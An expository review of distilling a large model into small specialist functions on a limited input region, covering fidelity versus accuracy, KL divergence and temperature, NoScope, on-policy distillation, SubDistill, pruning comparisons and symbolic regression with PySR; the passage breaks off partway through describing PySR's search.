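# Distilling Parts of a Large Model into Small Specialist Functions: Fidelity, Cost and Simplicity

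## Teachers, specialists and regions: the basic ideas

Model distillation replaces a complicated machine-learning model with a simpler one that gives approximately the same outputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) gives two main reasons for doing this. A smaller model costs less to run, and a transparent model, such as a short decision tree, lets a person see how an input leads to an output. Distillation often aims to copy the whole model, but a more modest version aims to copy it on only some inputs. For example, a company may use a large language model to answer one yes-or-no question a million times a month, without needing the model's knowledge of French or organic chemistry. A far smaller function may be enough for that question, even if no small function could replace the model on all inputs.

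*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) describes such a case. Scheduling software for home-care agencies uses a language model to decide whether to offer an open shift to a given caregiver, and a single shift can require up to 1,000 of these decisions. Wang used about 11,600 recorded decisions to train a smaller model to make only this type of decision.

### Definitions

The *teacher*, written f, is the large trained model. The *specialist*, written g, is the small function fitted to imitate the teacher's outputs; many papers call it a student or a surrogate. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), however, the specialist is a model tuned to one subject, and it serves as the teacher. The *region*, written D, is the limited range of inputs on which the specialist has to match the teacher. It can be a set, such as all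 numbers between 0 and 1, or a probability distribution, which also specifies how often each input occurs. Wang's region is the stream of prompts that the scheduling software produces.

The *disagreement rate* is the probability that the two give different answers on an input x drawn from the region:

Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

Boix-Adserà uses this quantity as the error in a formal definition of distillation. The definition does not use the true answer to the question. To estimate the rate, one draws inputs from the region, runs both functions on them and counts how often they disagree. Wang's specialist disagreed with the recorded decision on 77 of 880 cases not used in training, a rate of 8.75%.

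In the formula, f(x) is a single answer, but language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a yes in one run and a no in the next. When Wang reran the teacher on 150 of the recorded prompts, it repeated its earlier decision only 72.7% of the time. If the teacher gives its more common answer to a prompt with probability m, two runs agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², which is about 0.73 when m is 0.84. So if the recorded decisions were ordinary runs of the same random process, no fixed function could match more than about 84% of them (88% at the top of the error range for the 72.7%), yet the specialist's agreement was 91.3%. The recorded decisions were probably not ordinary runs, because Wang had dropped rejections whose stated reasons named no firm conflict, which may have left a more consistent set of decisions than a fresh run produces.

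### A toy example

The effect of the region is easiest to see with a teacher small enough to work through by hand. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(x), is a standard building block of neural networks that equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Let the teacher be the two-unit network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and the specialist be g(x) = 1.1x.

| x | f(x) | g(x) | error |
|---|---|---|---|
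| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.65 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Between 0 and 1 the second unit outputs zero, so f(x) is x and the error is 0.1x, which is at most 0.1. Above 1 the second unit switches on and f(x) becomes 2x − 1, which rises almost twice as fast as the specialist. At x = 2 the error reaches 0.8.

Even the best straight line for [0, 2], 1.5x − 0.25, is off by 0.25 at x = 0, 1 and 2, because a straight line cannot match the corner in the teacher. On [0, 1], the line g(x) = x is exact, so restricting the region makes the simple function good enough.

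For numerical outputs, the disagreement rate also needs a tolerance. The functions f and 1.1x are equal at only two points of [0, 2], so without a tolerance the rate would be 100%. If an error above 0.1 counts as disagreement, the rate on [0, 1] is zero. If x is spread evenly over [0, 2], the error exceeds 0.1 once x passes about 1.22, so the rate is 39%. If instead 99% of the inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1] and the remaining 1% evenly between 1 and 2, the rate drops to about 0.8%, but the worst error is still 0.8. A specialist can therefore satisfy a guarantee about a distribution while badly violating one about every input in a set.

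### Probabilities as outputs

Many teachers produce more than a single answer. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If the logits are z₁, z₂ and so on, class i gets the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose a teacher and a specialist must classify a photograph of a car as a car, a truck or a carrot. The teacher's logits for the three classes are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The specialist's logits are 2, 0 and 1, so its probabilities are 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. Both rank "car" first, so the disagreement rate does not count any difference between them, even though the specialist ranks "carrot" above "truck" and the teacher does not.

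The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, does register it. For teacher probabilities p and specialist probabilities q,

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The car term is zero because the two probabilities are equal. The truck term is 0.245 × ln(0.245/0.090) = 0.245, because the logarithm is 1, and the carrot term is 0.090 × (−1) = −0.090. The total is 0.155. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it grows without limit as the specialist's probability approaches zero for any class to which the teacher assigns a positive probability. Exchanging p and q generally changes the result, though not in this example.

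The teacher and the specialist can have different top answers even when the divergence between them is low. For example, if the teacher assigns three answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, and the specialist assigns them 0.39, 0.40 and 0.21, the divergence is only about 0.0003, but the teacher's top answer is the first and the specialist's is the second.

The teacher's small probabilities are worth copying because their ratios carry information about how it generalizes, which a bare label ("car") omits. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of an image classifier that may assign a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but one still many times larger than its chance of being a carrot. The paper's training method adds a "temperature" to the softmax to make the small probabilities count for more.

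### Fidelity and accuracy

*Fidelity* is how closely the specialist's outputs match the teacher's, whether or not the teacher is right. *Accuracy* is how often an output is correct by the true answer. Suppose a teacher sorts five e-mails into spam and not spam and gets two of them wrong. The first specialist copies it perfectly:

| | E-mail 1 | E-mail 2 | E-mail 3 | E-mail 4 | E-mail 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
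| True answer | spam | not spam | spam | not spam | spam |
| Teacher | spam | spam | spam | not spam | not spam |
| Specialist | spam | spam | spam | not spam | not spam |

Its fidelity is five out of five and its accuracy is three out of five. On e-mails 2 and 5 it is faithful and wrong. Now replace it with another specialist:

| | E-mail 1 | E-mail 2 | E-mail 3 | E-mail 4 | E-mail 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
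| True answer | spam | not spam | spam | not spam | spam |
| Teacher | spam | spam | spam | not spam | not spam |
| Specialist | spam | not spam | spam | not spam | spam |

This one is right every time, and its fidelity is only three out of five.

The specialist's accuracy cannot differ from the teacher's by more than the rate at which they disagree, because they disagree whenever one is right and the other is wrong. Wang's results are well within this limit. Accuracy there means agreement with one professional scheduler, who judged a sample of cases without knowing which system had made which decision. With the sample weighted to the full set, the specialist was right 88.8% of the time and the teacher 86.6%. On the 77 disagreements, the scheduler agreed with the specialist 48 times and with the teacher 29 times. The specialist wrongly rejected far fewer caregivers (2.4% of those the scheduler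 would have approved, against 9.8%) but wrongly approved more (27.3% of those the scheduler would have rejected, against 19.9%).

High agreement does not prove that one model copied the other. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two separately trained models with accuracies of 75% and 95%. They must agree on at least 70% of inputs, because both are right on at least that many.

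The same researchers found that fidelity and accuracy can move in opposite directions. When they trained a 56-layer image network to imitate another of identical design, adding synthetic images to the training data raised the student's agreement with the teacher but lowered its test accuracy. The student had been outperforming the teacher only because it copied imperfectly, and a perfect copy cannot outperform its teacher. When the teacher was instead an average of three networks, and so much better than the student, extra data raised both agreement and accuracy. The link also looks weak in language models. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation improved the smaller models' average performance by up to 10%, but on mathematical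 reasoning they found no statistically significant correlation between a student's score and its agreement with the teacher.

Whether accuracy or fidelity matters depends on the purpose. A manager who wants well-staffed shifts needs accuracy, and may prefer a specialist that differs from the teacher where the teacher is wrong. Fidelity matters when the purpose is to learn what the teacher computes, because the specialist must then reproduce the teacher's mistakes as well.

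### What "cheap" can mean

The most common measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers it stores. This count largely determines how much memory the model takes up. Another measure is the amount of arithmetic per answer, usually counted in floating-point operations. A model with more parameters does not always do more arithmetic. Sparse models, for example, can have enormous numbers of parameters while doing about as much arithmetic as ordinary ones. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) compares three variants of the Transformer, the design behind most language models, and finds that their ranking reverses when a different efficiency measure is used.

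A business is more likely to measure cost in money per query. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. A question of 2,000 tokens with an answer of 100 therefore costs two cents, and a million of them cost $20,000. Wang's teacher was a much cheaper model, at $1.90 to $7.70 per 1,000 decisions, and the estimate for the specialist was $0.19 to $0.38. The lower figures assume a rented graphics processor that is always busy; an agency with few decisions to make would also pay for idle hours. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates of how fast the cost of a fixed level of performance falls, which range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the task and the level. A specialist may therefore save much less when compared with next year's teacher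 than with this year's.

Fitting the specialist also takes resources, mainly queries to the teacher. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) reports queries separately from processor hours, elapsed time and memory, which is sensible because each query to a teacher behind a paid interface costs money. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that distillation uses compute more efficiently than ordinary training only up to a threshold that depends on the student's size, and only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. Someone replacing part of a model already in service meets the second condition because the teacher already exists.

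A longer formula makes more work for people as well as machines. We can measure its length by counting symbols: 1.1x has three (a number, a multiplication and a variable), while the toy teacher has seven. Checking that the specialist matches the teacher also takes work, whether a person does it by reading or a program does it by proof. A network with few parameters can take little compute to run and still be hard to check.

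### From model compression to specialist networks

Imitating a network with something simpler is an old idea. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network and builds a decision tree from the answers. Craven and Shavlik wanted a tree that people could understand, and they already used the word "fidelity" for how closely the tree matched the network.

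Saving computing resources became a prominent aim in 2006, when Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published their work on model compression. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) describes the method. The teacher was an ensemble, a large collection of models whose outputs are combined. The researchers passed unlabelled data through it, recorded its scores, and trained a single small neural network on those scores instead of the original labels. The small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensemble and were often just as accurate.

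Ba and Caruana then applied the method to networks with a single nonlinear hidden layer. On a standard speech-recognition test, a shallow network with about 12 million parameters had an error rate of 23.1% when they trained it on the true labels. A shallow network of about the same size reached 21.6% when they trained it to imitate an ensemble of deep networks. That was slightly below the rate for a deep network of that size (21.9%) but well above the ensemble's 18.5%. So a small network could represent a better function than ordinary training had found. Ba and Caruana concluded that the complexity of a learned function is different from the size of the model best suited to learning it.

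Hinton and colleagues generalized the method in 2015 and named it "distillation". On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when they also trained it to match the large network's probabilities.

Their paper also introduced networks called specialists, for a different purpose. Google had an internal collection of 100 million images with 15,000 labels, and a single generalist network had taken about six months to train on it. Hinton and colleagues grouped classes that the generalist tended to predict together, such as kinds of bridge, and trained 61 specialists. Each specialist covered 300 classes and put everything else into a "dustbin" class. The specialists started with copies of the generalist's weights, so training took days instead of weeks. Adding them raised overall accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1%. When the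 test used only images from the specialists' classes and allowed only those classes as answers, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 45.9%.

Those specialists were about as large as the generalist and were meant to outperform it where it was weak. The generalist still ran on every image, because its first guess determined which specialists to run, so each specialist added computation. A specialist as defined above is much smaller than its teacher, is meant to match it, and saves computation only on inputs where the teacher does not have to run.

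## Training a small network on the region

The most common way to make a specialist is to train a small neural network to reproduce the teacher's outputs on a chosen region. The developer collects inputs from the region, records the teacher's output for each, trains the small network on some of these pairs, and uses the rest to check how closely it matches the teacher. The inputs do not need to be labelled with correct answers, because training and testing both use the teacher's outputs.

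*NoScope* (Kang, Emmons and colleagues, 2017) automates all of this for video. The user picks a video stream, a kind of object (such as buses) and a large object detector, called the "reference model", to act as the teacher. NoScope then lists the times when the object is visible. The fastest accurate detectors of the day processed 30 to 80 frames per second on a graphics processor costing $4,000 or more, so one processor could follow only one or two cameras. Much of that work was unnecessary for a fixed camera, because the detectors could recognize thousands of kinds of object from many angles, while a webcam in Taipei showed buses from only a few.

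NoScope runs the teacher on part of the video and trains small networks on the results. These networks have two or four convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring pixels, followed by a layer of 32 to 256 neurons. An optimizer searches for the fastest setup that meets the user's error targets. The whole search takes about as long as labelling the sample with the teacher. When the chosen specialist's output for a frame is uncertain, NoScope sends the frame to the teacher. A separate check skips frames that hardly differ from a recent one.

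The system processed video at 265 to 15,500 times real time, so an hour of video took between 14 seconds and a quarter of a second. These figures are relative to the video's playing speed, not the teacher's speed. The small networks alone were up to 340 times faster than the teacher, so the highest figures also depend on skipping frames.

NoScope's users set targets for the rates of false positives and false negatives, both of which Kang and colleagues define relative to the teacher. A false positive, for example, is a frame where NoScope reports a bus and the teacher would not have. The targets therefore concern fidelity, and the paper's 1–5% loss of "accuracy" is best read as disagreement with the teacher.

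### Choosing the region

Malashin and Ilyukhin (2025), in *Neural network task specialization via domain constraining*, found that which classes a region contains matters more than how many. They took a network of 2.5 million parameters that recognized 1,000 kinds of object and continued training copies of it on subsets of the classes. When the classes in a subset were related in meaning, such as 398 kinds of animal, the share of images with the right class among the top two guesses rose by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 0.1 for random subsets of the same sizes.

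The likely reason is that most errors confuse related classes, such as two breeds of dog. A network trained only on animals can use its capacity to distinguish related classes, whereas a random subset splits them up. Malashin and Ilyukhin trained on true labels and did not shrink the network, so their result is only indirect evidence about small copies of a teacher, but it suggests that a coherent region is likely to work better than an arbitrary one of the same size.

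The inputs should then resemble those the specialist will meet in use, in roughly the same proportions. How many are needed depends on the form of the specialist, and for decision trees there are theorems about it. (There are also methods that compile a small add-on for a language model from a written specification of the task.)

### The loss and its temperature

To make the teacher's small probabilities count for more, Hinton and colleagues divide the logits of both networks by the same temperature T during training, before applying the softmax. If the teacher's logits are vᵢ and the specialist's are zᵢ, the softened probabilities are

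pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T) and qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

and the specialist minimizes

L = T² · KL(p‖q).

If the teacher's logits for car, truck and carrot are 10, 5 and 0, their probabilities at temperature T = 1 are 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, so carrot has almost no effect on training. At T = 5 the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. After training, the specialist runs at T = 1.

When true labels are available, people often add an ordinary loss on the labels, which helps accuracy at some cost in fidelity.

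As T grows, training on probabilities turns into matching the raw logits, and the factor T² comes from the same calculation. Training changes each of the specialist's logits according to the slope of the loss. Without the factor T², that slope is

∂KL/∂zᵢ = (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T.

When T is large compared with the logits, exp(x/T) is approximately 1 + x/T. We can also assume that each network's logits average zero, since adding a constant to all of them leaves the softmax unchanged. With N classes, both denominators are then approximately N, so qᵢ ≈ (1 + zᵢ/T)/N and pᵢ ≈ (1 + vᵢ/T)/N. Subtracting gives

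∂KL/∂zᵢ ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(N·T²).

Apart from the constant 1/(N·T²), this is the slope of ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)². So, as Hinton and colleagues showed, distillation at high temperature amounts to minimizing the squared difference between the logits, which Caruana and his collaborators had done earlier. The slope shrinks as 1/T². According to *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), the loss is therefore conventionally multiplied by T² to keep its slope comparable to that of the ordinary loss on labels.

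The approximation improves quickly as T rises. In the earlier example, where the teacher's logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the specialist's are 2, 0 and 1, the formula gives a slope of −1/(3T²) for the truck logit. At T = 1 this is −0.333, more than twice the exact slope of −0.155. At T = 20 it is within 3% of the exact slope.

For a specialist, an intermediate temperature is probably a better starting point than a high one. Hinton and colleagues found that intermediate temperatures worked best when the student was much too small to capture all of the teacher's knowledge, and a specialist is small by design. At lower temperatures, the loss mostly ignores logits far below the average. They point out that the teacher's own training hardly constrained those logits, so ignoring them may remove noise, but it may also discard useful knowledge.

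### Inputs that the specialist produces itself

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. When a specialist generates text, the region therefore includes its own unfinished answers. This does not happen in NoScope, where the specialist's outputs do not affect later camera frames.

A specialist trained only on text written by the teacher gets no practice with the situations that follow its own mistakes. Suppose each token it generates has a 1% chance of being one the teacher would never write. The chance of an answer containing no such token is then 37% for 100 tokens and 0.7% for 500. After the first such token, the specialist is working on inputs it has never trained on, so further mistakes become more likely.

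Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, deals with this by letting the student write the training text. ("On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in training.) The student writes an answer to each prompt, and one pass through the teacher gives the probability the teacher would have assigned to every token in it. With f for the teacher and g for the student, the penalty on each token is

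ln g(token | text so far) − ln f(token | text so far).

For example, if the student gives a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is ln 50, or about 3.9. If both give it 0.5, the penalty is zero. Training then makes heavily penalized tokens less likely, using the same update rule as reinforcement learning. The update for each token uses only that token's penalty and ignores its effect on later tokens.

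The penalty averaged over the student's own text is the reverse KL divergence, KL(g‖f), which swaps the two distributions. The ordinary KL, KL(f‖g), is large whenever the student gives little probability to something the teacher might write, so a small student has to spread its probability over all the teacher's ways of answering. The reverse KL is large when the student writes things the teacher would not, so a student can keep it low by learning only one of the teacher's ways of answering.

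One example in the post is a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as an arithmetic problem. The tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning received high penalties, but the wrong final answer received none because it was entirely predictable from that reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have marked the whole answer wrong without locating the error.

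The cost comparison started from Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, after it had been trained on 400,000 answers written by a larger model. At that point it scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using roughly 77,000 prompts, raised the score to 70%.

| Route from 60% to about 70% | Teacher's computation | Student's computation |
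|---|---|---|
| More teacher-written answers (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation takes about 9 times fewer floating-point operations if the teacher's answers already exist and the compute used to write them isn't counted, and about 30 times fewer if the teacher has to write them first.

These ratios call for caution for two reasons. Thinking Machines Lab estimated the compute for the more demanding alternative by extending a trend line from 400,000 answers to 2 million, rather than running it. The table also includes compute for a 32-billion-parameter teacher, although the experiment used an 8-billion-parameter one because it did slightly better. The teacher and student were therefore the same size, so the result is about training with less compute, not about shrinking a model. The Qwen team did measure both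 methods. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 processor-hours, and reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920.

A student trained on its own text never gets a score for a kind of token it never writes, so this method cannot teach it anything entirely new. The experiment therefore began with teacher-written answers.

Distillation can work with a single prompt, because one prompt can produce many different texts. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained the base model with reinforcement learning to make a teacher, then distilled the teacher back into the base model with one mathematics problem as the only prompt. After 5,120 attempts at that problem, the student roughly matched the teacher on AIME'24. The two models differed only by that round of reinforcement learning, so the result is weak evidence about how many prompts a much smaller specialist would need.

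### Copying only the relevant part of the teacher's representation

The methods described so far use only the teacher's outputs. With access to the teacher's internals, one can also train the specialist to match the activations, which are the lists of numbers that the teacher's layers pass on. But most of what a layer represents has nothing to do with the region, so a specialist that only distinguishes kinds of truck would waste capacity on reproducing features for birds.

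SubDistill, the method of Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, tries to avoid this. Let a_f and a_g be the activations of teacher and specialist at corresponding layers for the same image, and μ_f and μ_g their averages. The loss at that layer is the average over images of

‖V(a_g − μ_g) − Uᵀ(a_f − μ_f)‖².

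The matrix U selects a few directions in the teacher's activations, one for each number in the specialist's activations at that layer, and the loss ignores the rest. Chormai and colleagues pick the directions that contribute most, on the chosen task, to the gap between the teacher's scores for its top two classes, with extra terms for stability. V aligns the specialist's activations with these directions. It can rotate or reflect the activations but not stretch them, so the specialist has to do the modelling itself. The total loss adds this layer loss, computed at four layers, to the usual KL divergence at the output.

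The largest gains came when they distilled a large image network, WResNet101, into one designed for mobile phones:

| Task | Teacher | Outputs only | Best earlier layer method | SubDistill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wading birds | 98.4% | 89.1% | 91.3% | 96.8% |
| Trucks | 93.6% | 76.7% | 78.4% | 89.1% |
| Domestic cats | 74.8% | 60.3% | 66.4% | 73.1% |

These accuracies are averages over three runs. With a quarter of the training images, SubDistill's advantage on wading birds grew, with 91.2% accuracy against 77.1% for outputs only. Chormai and colleagues also compared heat maps of the pixels behind each decision for a different pair of networks. The SubDistill student's maps resembled the teacher's more closely than the other students' did, which is some evidence of fidelity beyond the final answer.

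Picking the relevant directions contributes less to this improvement than the method's name suggests. Replacing the selected directions with random ones lowered accuracy on trucks from 89.1% to 86.3%. Using the directions in which the teacher's activations vary most, regardless of their effect on its decision, gave 88.9% on trucks and raised accuracy on cats from 73.1% to 75.1%. Not subtracting the specialist's average activation had a larger effect on trucks than either change, lowering accuracy to 83.6%. So a good part of the improvement comes from better-behaved optimization. The experiments cover only image classification, and the method cannot work with a teacher behind a paid interface that returns only answers.

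### Skills that narrow data does not teach

All these methods assume that a small network can learn the region from examples of it. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built a task where this assumption fails. The task uses parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the relevant bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The input has 64 random bits, and each of four simple subtasks is to compute the parity of its own four bits. Four additional "control" bits indicate which subtasks are switched on. In the composite task, all four subtasks are on, and the answer is the parity of all 16 relevant bits.

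Forty networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, were trained on an equal mix of the four simple subtasks and the composite one. Within 2 billion examples, 27 learned the composite task, most within 200 million. Another 40 networks were then trained on the composite task alone, again for 2 billion examples. None learned it, even though they saw five times as many composite examples.

The composite task is hard to learn directly because a network that uses only 15 of the 16 bits can do no better than guess, so training gets no signal of partial progress. But the parity of 16 bits is also the parity of four smaller parities, so a network that has learned the simple subtasks only has to combine four results. The effect of depth is consistent with this explanation. With one hidden layer instead of two, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite task from the broad data, and they took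 longer.

Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and note that many real skills, such as driving a car, do not need broad training. The networks also learned from correct labels, not from a teacher. But a teacher that had mastered the task would give nearly the same labels, so a specialist that started from random weights and saw only composite inputs would presumably get stuck too. In such cases one could add the simpler tasks to the training data, even though they lie outside the region, or start from the teacher's weights.

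### Pruning against distillation

Pruning takes the second option. It removes parts of the large network and usually trains the remainder a little more (recovery training). Isolating a skill this way would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. To check whether this is so, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks and removed the neurons that mattered least for one family. In many networks the skill for the other family partly survived, since a little training brought some of it back even after they had pruned as heavily as they could while keeping the wanted skill. The two skills were much more entangled for some random starting weights than for others.

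A penalty on the weights helped. For each neuron it takes the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and it adds these up over all neurons, which pushes whole neurons towards zero. After 10,000 steps of training on the wanted family with this penalty, the network tolerated more pruning and the unwanted skill did not return at any level of it. (What scattered skills imply about the simplicity of the teacher is a separate question.)

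Michaud and colleagues next compared pruning with distillation on handwritten digits. The starting network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and classified 98.7% of test images correctly. The narrow task was to recognize only the even digits, with at least 97% accuracy. They tried four methods: training a small network from scratch, distilling into a small network at T = 20, pruning gradually with the penalty, and pruning all at once followed by recovery training. Averaged over ten runs, both kinds of pruning needed fewer training examples than the other two methods for a given number of hidden neurons. Only the two pruning methods could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

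For language models, the narrow task was to predict the next token in Python files. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and trained it further on Python. For comparison, they trained new networks of nine sizes from scratch and distilled the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B into new networks at a temperature of 2. For a given network size and amount of Python data, pruning reached a much lower prediction error than either training from scratch or distillation.

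The pruning method estimates how much the error would change if a component's weights θᵢ were set to zero. The estimate is |Σᵢ θᵢ · ∂L/∂θᵢ|, where L is the error on Python files, and a single calculation covers the whole network. Immediately after pruning, networks pruned this way performed better than networks with components removed at random, but recovery training closed the gap. One test removed half the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. By the time the targeted version had recovered the original model's error of about 1.3, the random version had an error of 1.301.

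Michaud and colleagues conclude that Python skill does not sit in a separable set of neurons, or at least not in one they could find with their scores. When they compared the estimated effect of removing a component with the actual effect, the correlation (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for the channels, so the "targeted" choice of channels may have been close to random.

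The paper states several other limits. The pruning method was simple and greedy, and a better one might separate skills more cleanly. The researchers did not tune the training settings to the size of each language model, so those results are probably worse than they could be, and they call the comparison with distillation tentative. In the digit and Python experiments, they did not test what the pruned models could still do outside the narrow task. They also measured accuracy and prediction error, not agreement with the original model, so the experiments do not show which method copies it more faithfully.

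There is a more basic problem with the comparison. The pruned language model began with everything it had learned in its original training, whereas the distilled ones began with random weights. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, measured how much such a head start is worth, though for general text and without distillation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, removed half of it and retrained the rest on 50 billion. Then they trained networks of the same shape from scratch, either on the same 50 billion tokens or on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests:

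| What they removed | Pruned, then 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 50 billion | From scratch, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Width of the layers | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Individual weights | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

The first two rows use the Minitron methods, and the third uses a method called Wanda. Removing whole layers or narrowing them reduced the training data needed, but a longer training run from scratch eventually gave better results. Removing individual weights still had an advantage over the longer run, but the resulting network runs hardly any faster on ordinary hardware because the gaps are scattered. The advantage of starting from a pruned model also shrank with heavier pruning, and had almost disappeared once about 81% of the model was removed.

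This is discouraging for specialists, which should be far smaller than a fifth of the teacher's size. But pruning still did better on the digit network, even with about 99% of the hidden neurons removed. Perhaps a head start lasts longer when the region is narrow and easy, but neither paper tests that.

Pruning and distillation also work together, with the unpruned model as teacher. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (*ShortOPD*, 2026) removed 9 of the 36 layers of a 4-billion-parameter model and compared ways of repairing it, using average scores over eight tests of mathematics, code and open-ended writing.

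| Training after pruning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7 |
| On existing human or model answers | 21.2 |
| On answers written by the teacher | 28.6 |
| On the teacher's probabilities for existing answers | 30.5 |
| On the teacher's probabilities for the pruned model's own answers | 48.5 |
| (Unpruned model) | 75.2 |

With the same teacher and prompts, switching to training on the pruned model's own answers added 18 points. This is much better evidence for on-policy training than the extrapolated cost figures above, because Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of training. The gain was only 6 to 9 points when they narrowed the layers, whether or not they also removed some.

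The damaged model often repeated itself, and it learned almost nothing from the repeated text. ShortOPD therefore shortens the training answers while repetition is frequent and lengthens them again later. This made training faster but hardly changed the final scores.

In the same paper, the repaired model did much worse on parts of the region that the collected inputs missed. When other prompts replaced the mathematics prompts, the model scored 8.0% instead of 62.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without the code prompts, it scored 0.6% instead of 43.9% on the HumanEval programming test.

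Mixture-of-experts models have more natural pieces to remove. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, recorded which experts the router used when GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, translated text. They then removed the least used. With half the experts gone and no retraining, the average score on a translation-quality scale from 0 to 1 fell only from 0.942 to 0.930. Random removal did far worse. This is consistent with the Python result, where random pruning also started out behind and caught up only after recovery training.

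Heavier pruning, which removed 69% of the experts, lowered the score to 0.859, and training on 10,000 translations by the original model raised it to 0.904. In the heaviest pruning, Martin and colleagues kept one expert in eight, leaving 4.2 billion of the original 20.9 billion parameters. This model scored 0.871 after the same training, while TranslateGemma-4B, a translation model of about the same size, scored 0.945. So extracting a small model from a large one may not be worthwhile when a good small model for the task already exists. Pruning also saves mainly memory, because the pruned model still uses four experts for each token.

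The boldest figures come from *How do models lose weight without crying?*, which Deus Experiments published in November 2026 about its own product, Chantless. It describes a system that searches a frozen model for the parts a task needs and extracts them without training any weights. One extract, for calling software functions, has 21% of the original file size and matches the original in 97.13% of cases. Another, for detecting AI-written text, has 10% of the size and keeps 99.76% of the original's correct decisions. A third, for working in a computer terminal, has 36% of the size and scores 77.8% on a benchmark where the full model scores 74.7%.

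These numbers do not measure fidelity as defined earlier. The first two count only cases that the original model got right, so they do not measure whether the extract reproduces the original's mistakes. Deus Experiments also shrinks its files both by pruning and by storing weights at lower precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 would by itself reduce a file to about a quarter of its size, so a file at 36% of the original size is not evidence that much of the network was removed.

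## Fitting a formula to the network's outputs

A specialist can be a short formula instead of a network. On a narrow enough region, the formula may match the teacher, and it takes almost no compute to run. A person can also read it, differentiate it and check it by hand.

Training a network adjusts the numbers in an expression whose form the developer has already chosen. Symbolic regression also searches for the form, using the same pairs of inputs and teacher outputs. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, an open-source program for symbolic regression. Trying every formula is practical only for very short ones, because the number of possible forms grows exponentially with length and each form can contain constants with any real value. PySR uses an evolutionary search instead.

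### How PySR searches

PySR stores each formula as a tree. The tree for 1.1x + 2 has an addition at the top, with the constant 2 on one branch and a multiplication of 1.1 and x on the other. The formula's complexity is the number of nodes in the tree, here five. Users can count some operators as more than one node, or restrict what a formula may contain. For example, PySR's *Features and Options* shows how to allow only a constant or a single variable as an exponent.

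The search goes as follows, with the default settings from Cranmer's paper:

1. PySR creates 40 separate populations of 1,000 random formulas, each with three nodes.
2. It draws 12 formulas at random from a population and ranks them by error. The best one wins with probability 0.9. If it does not win, the next best gets the same chance, and so on.
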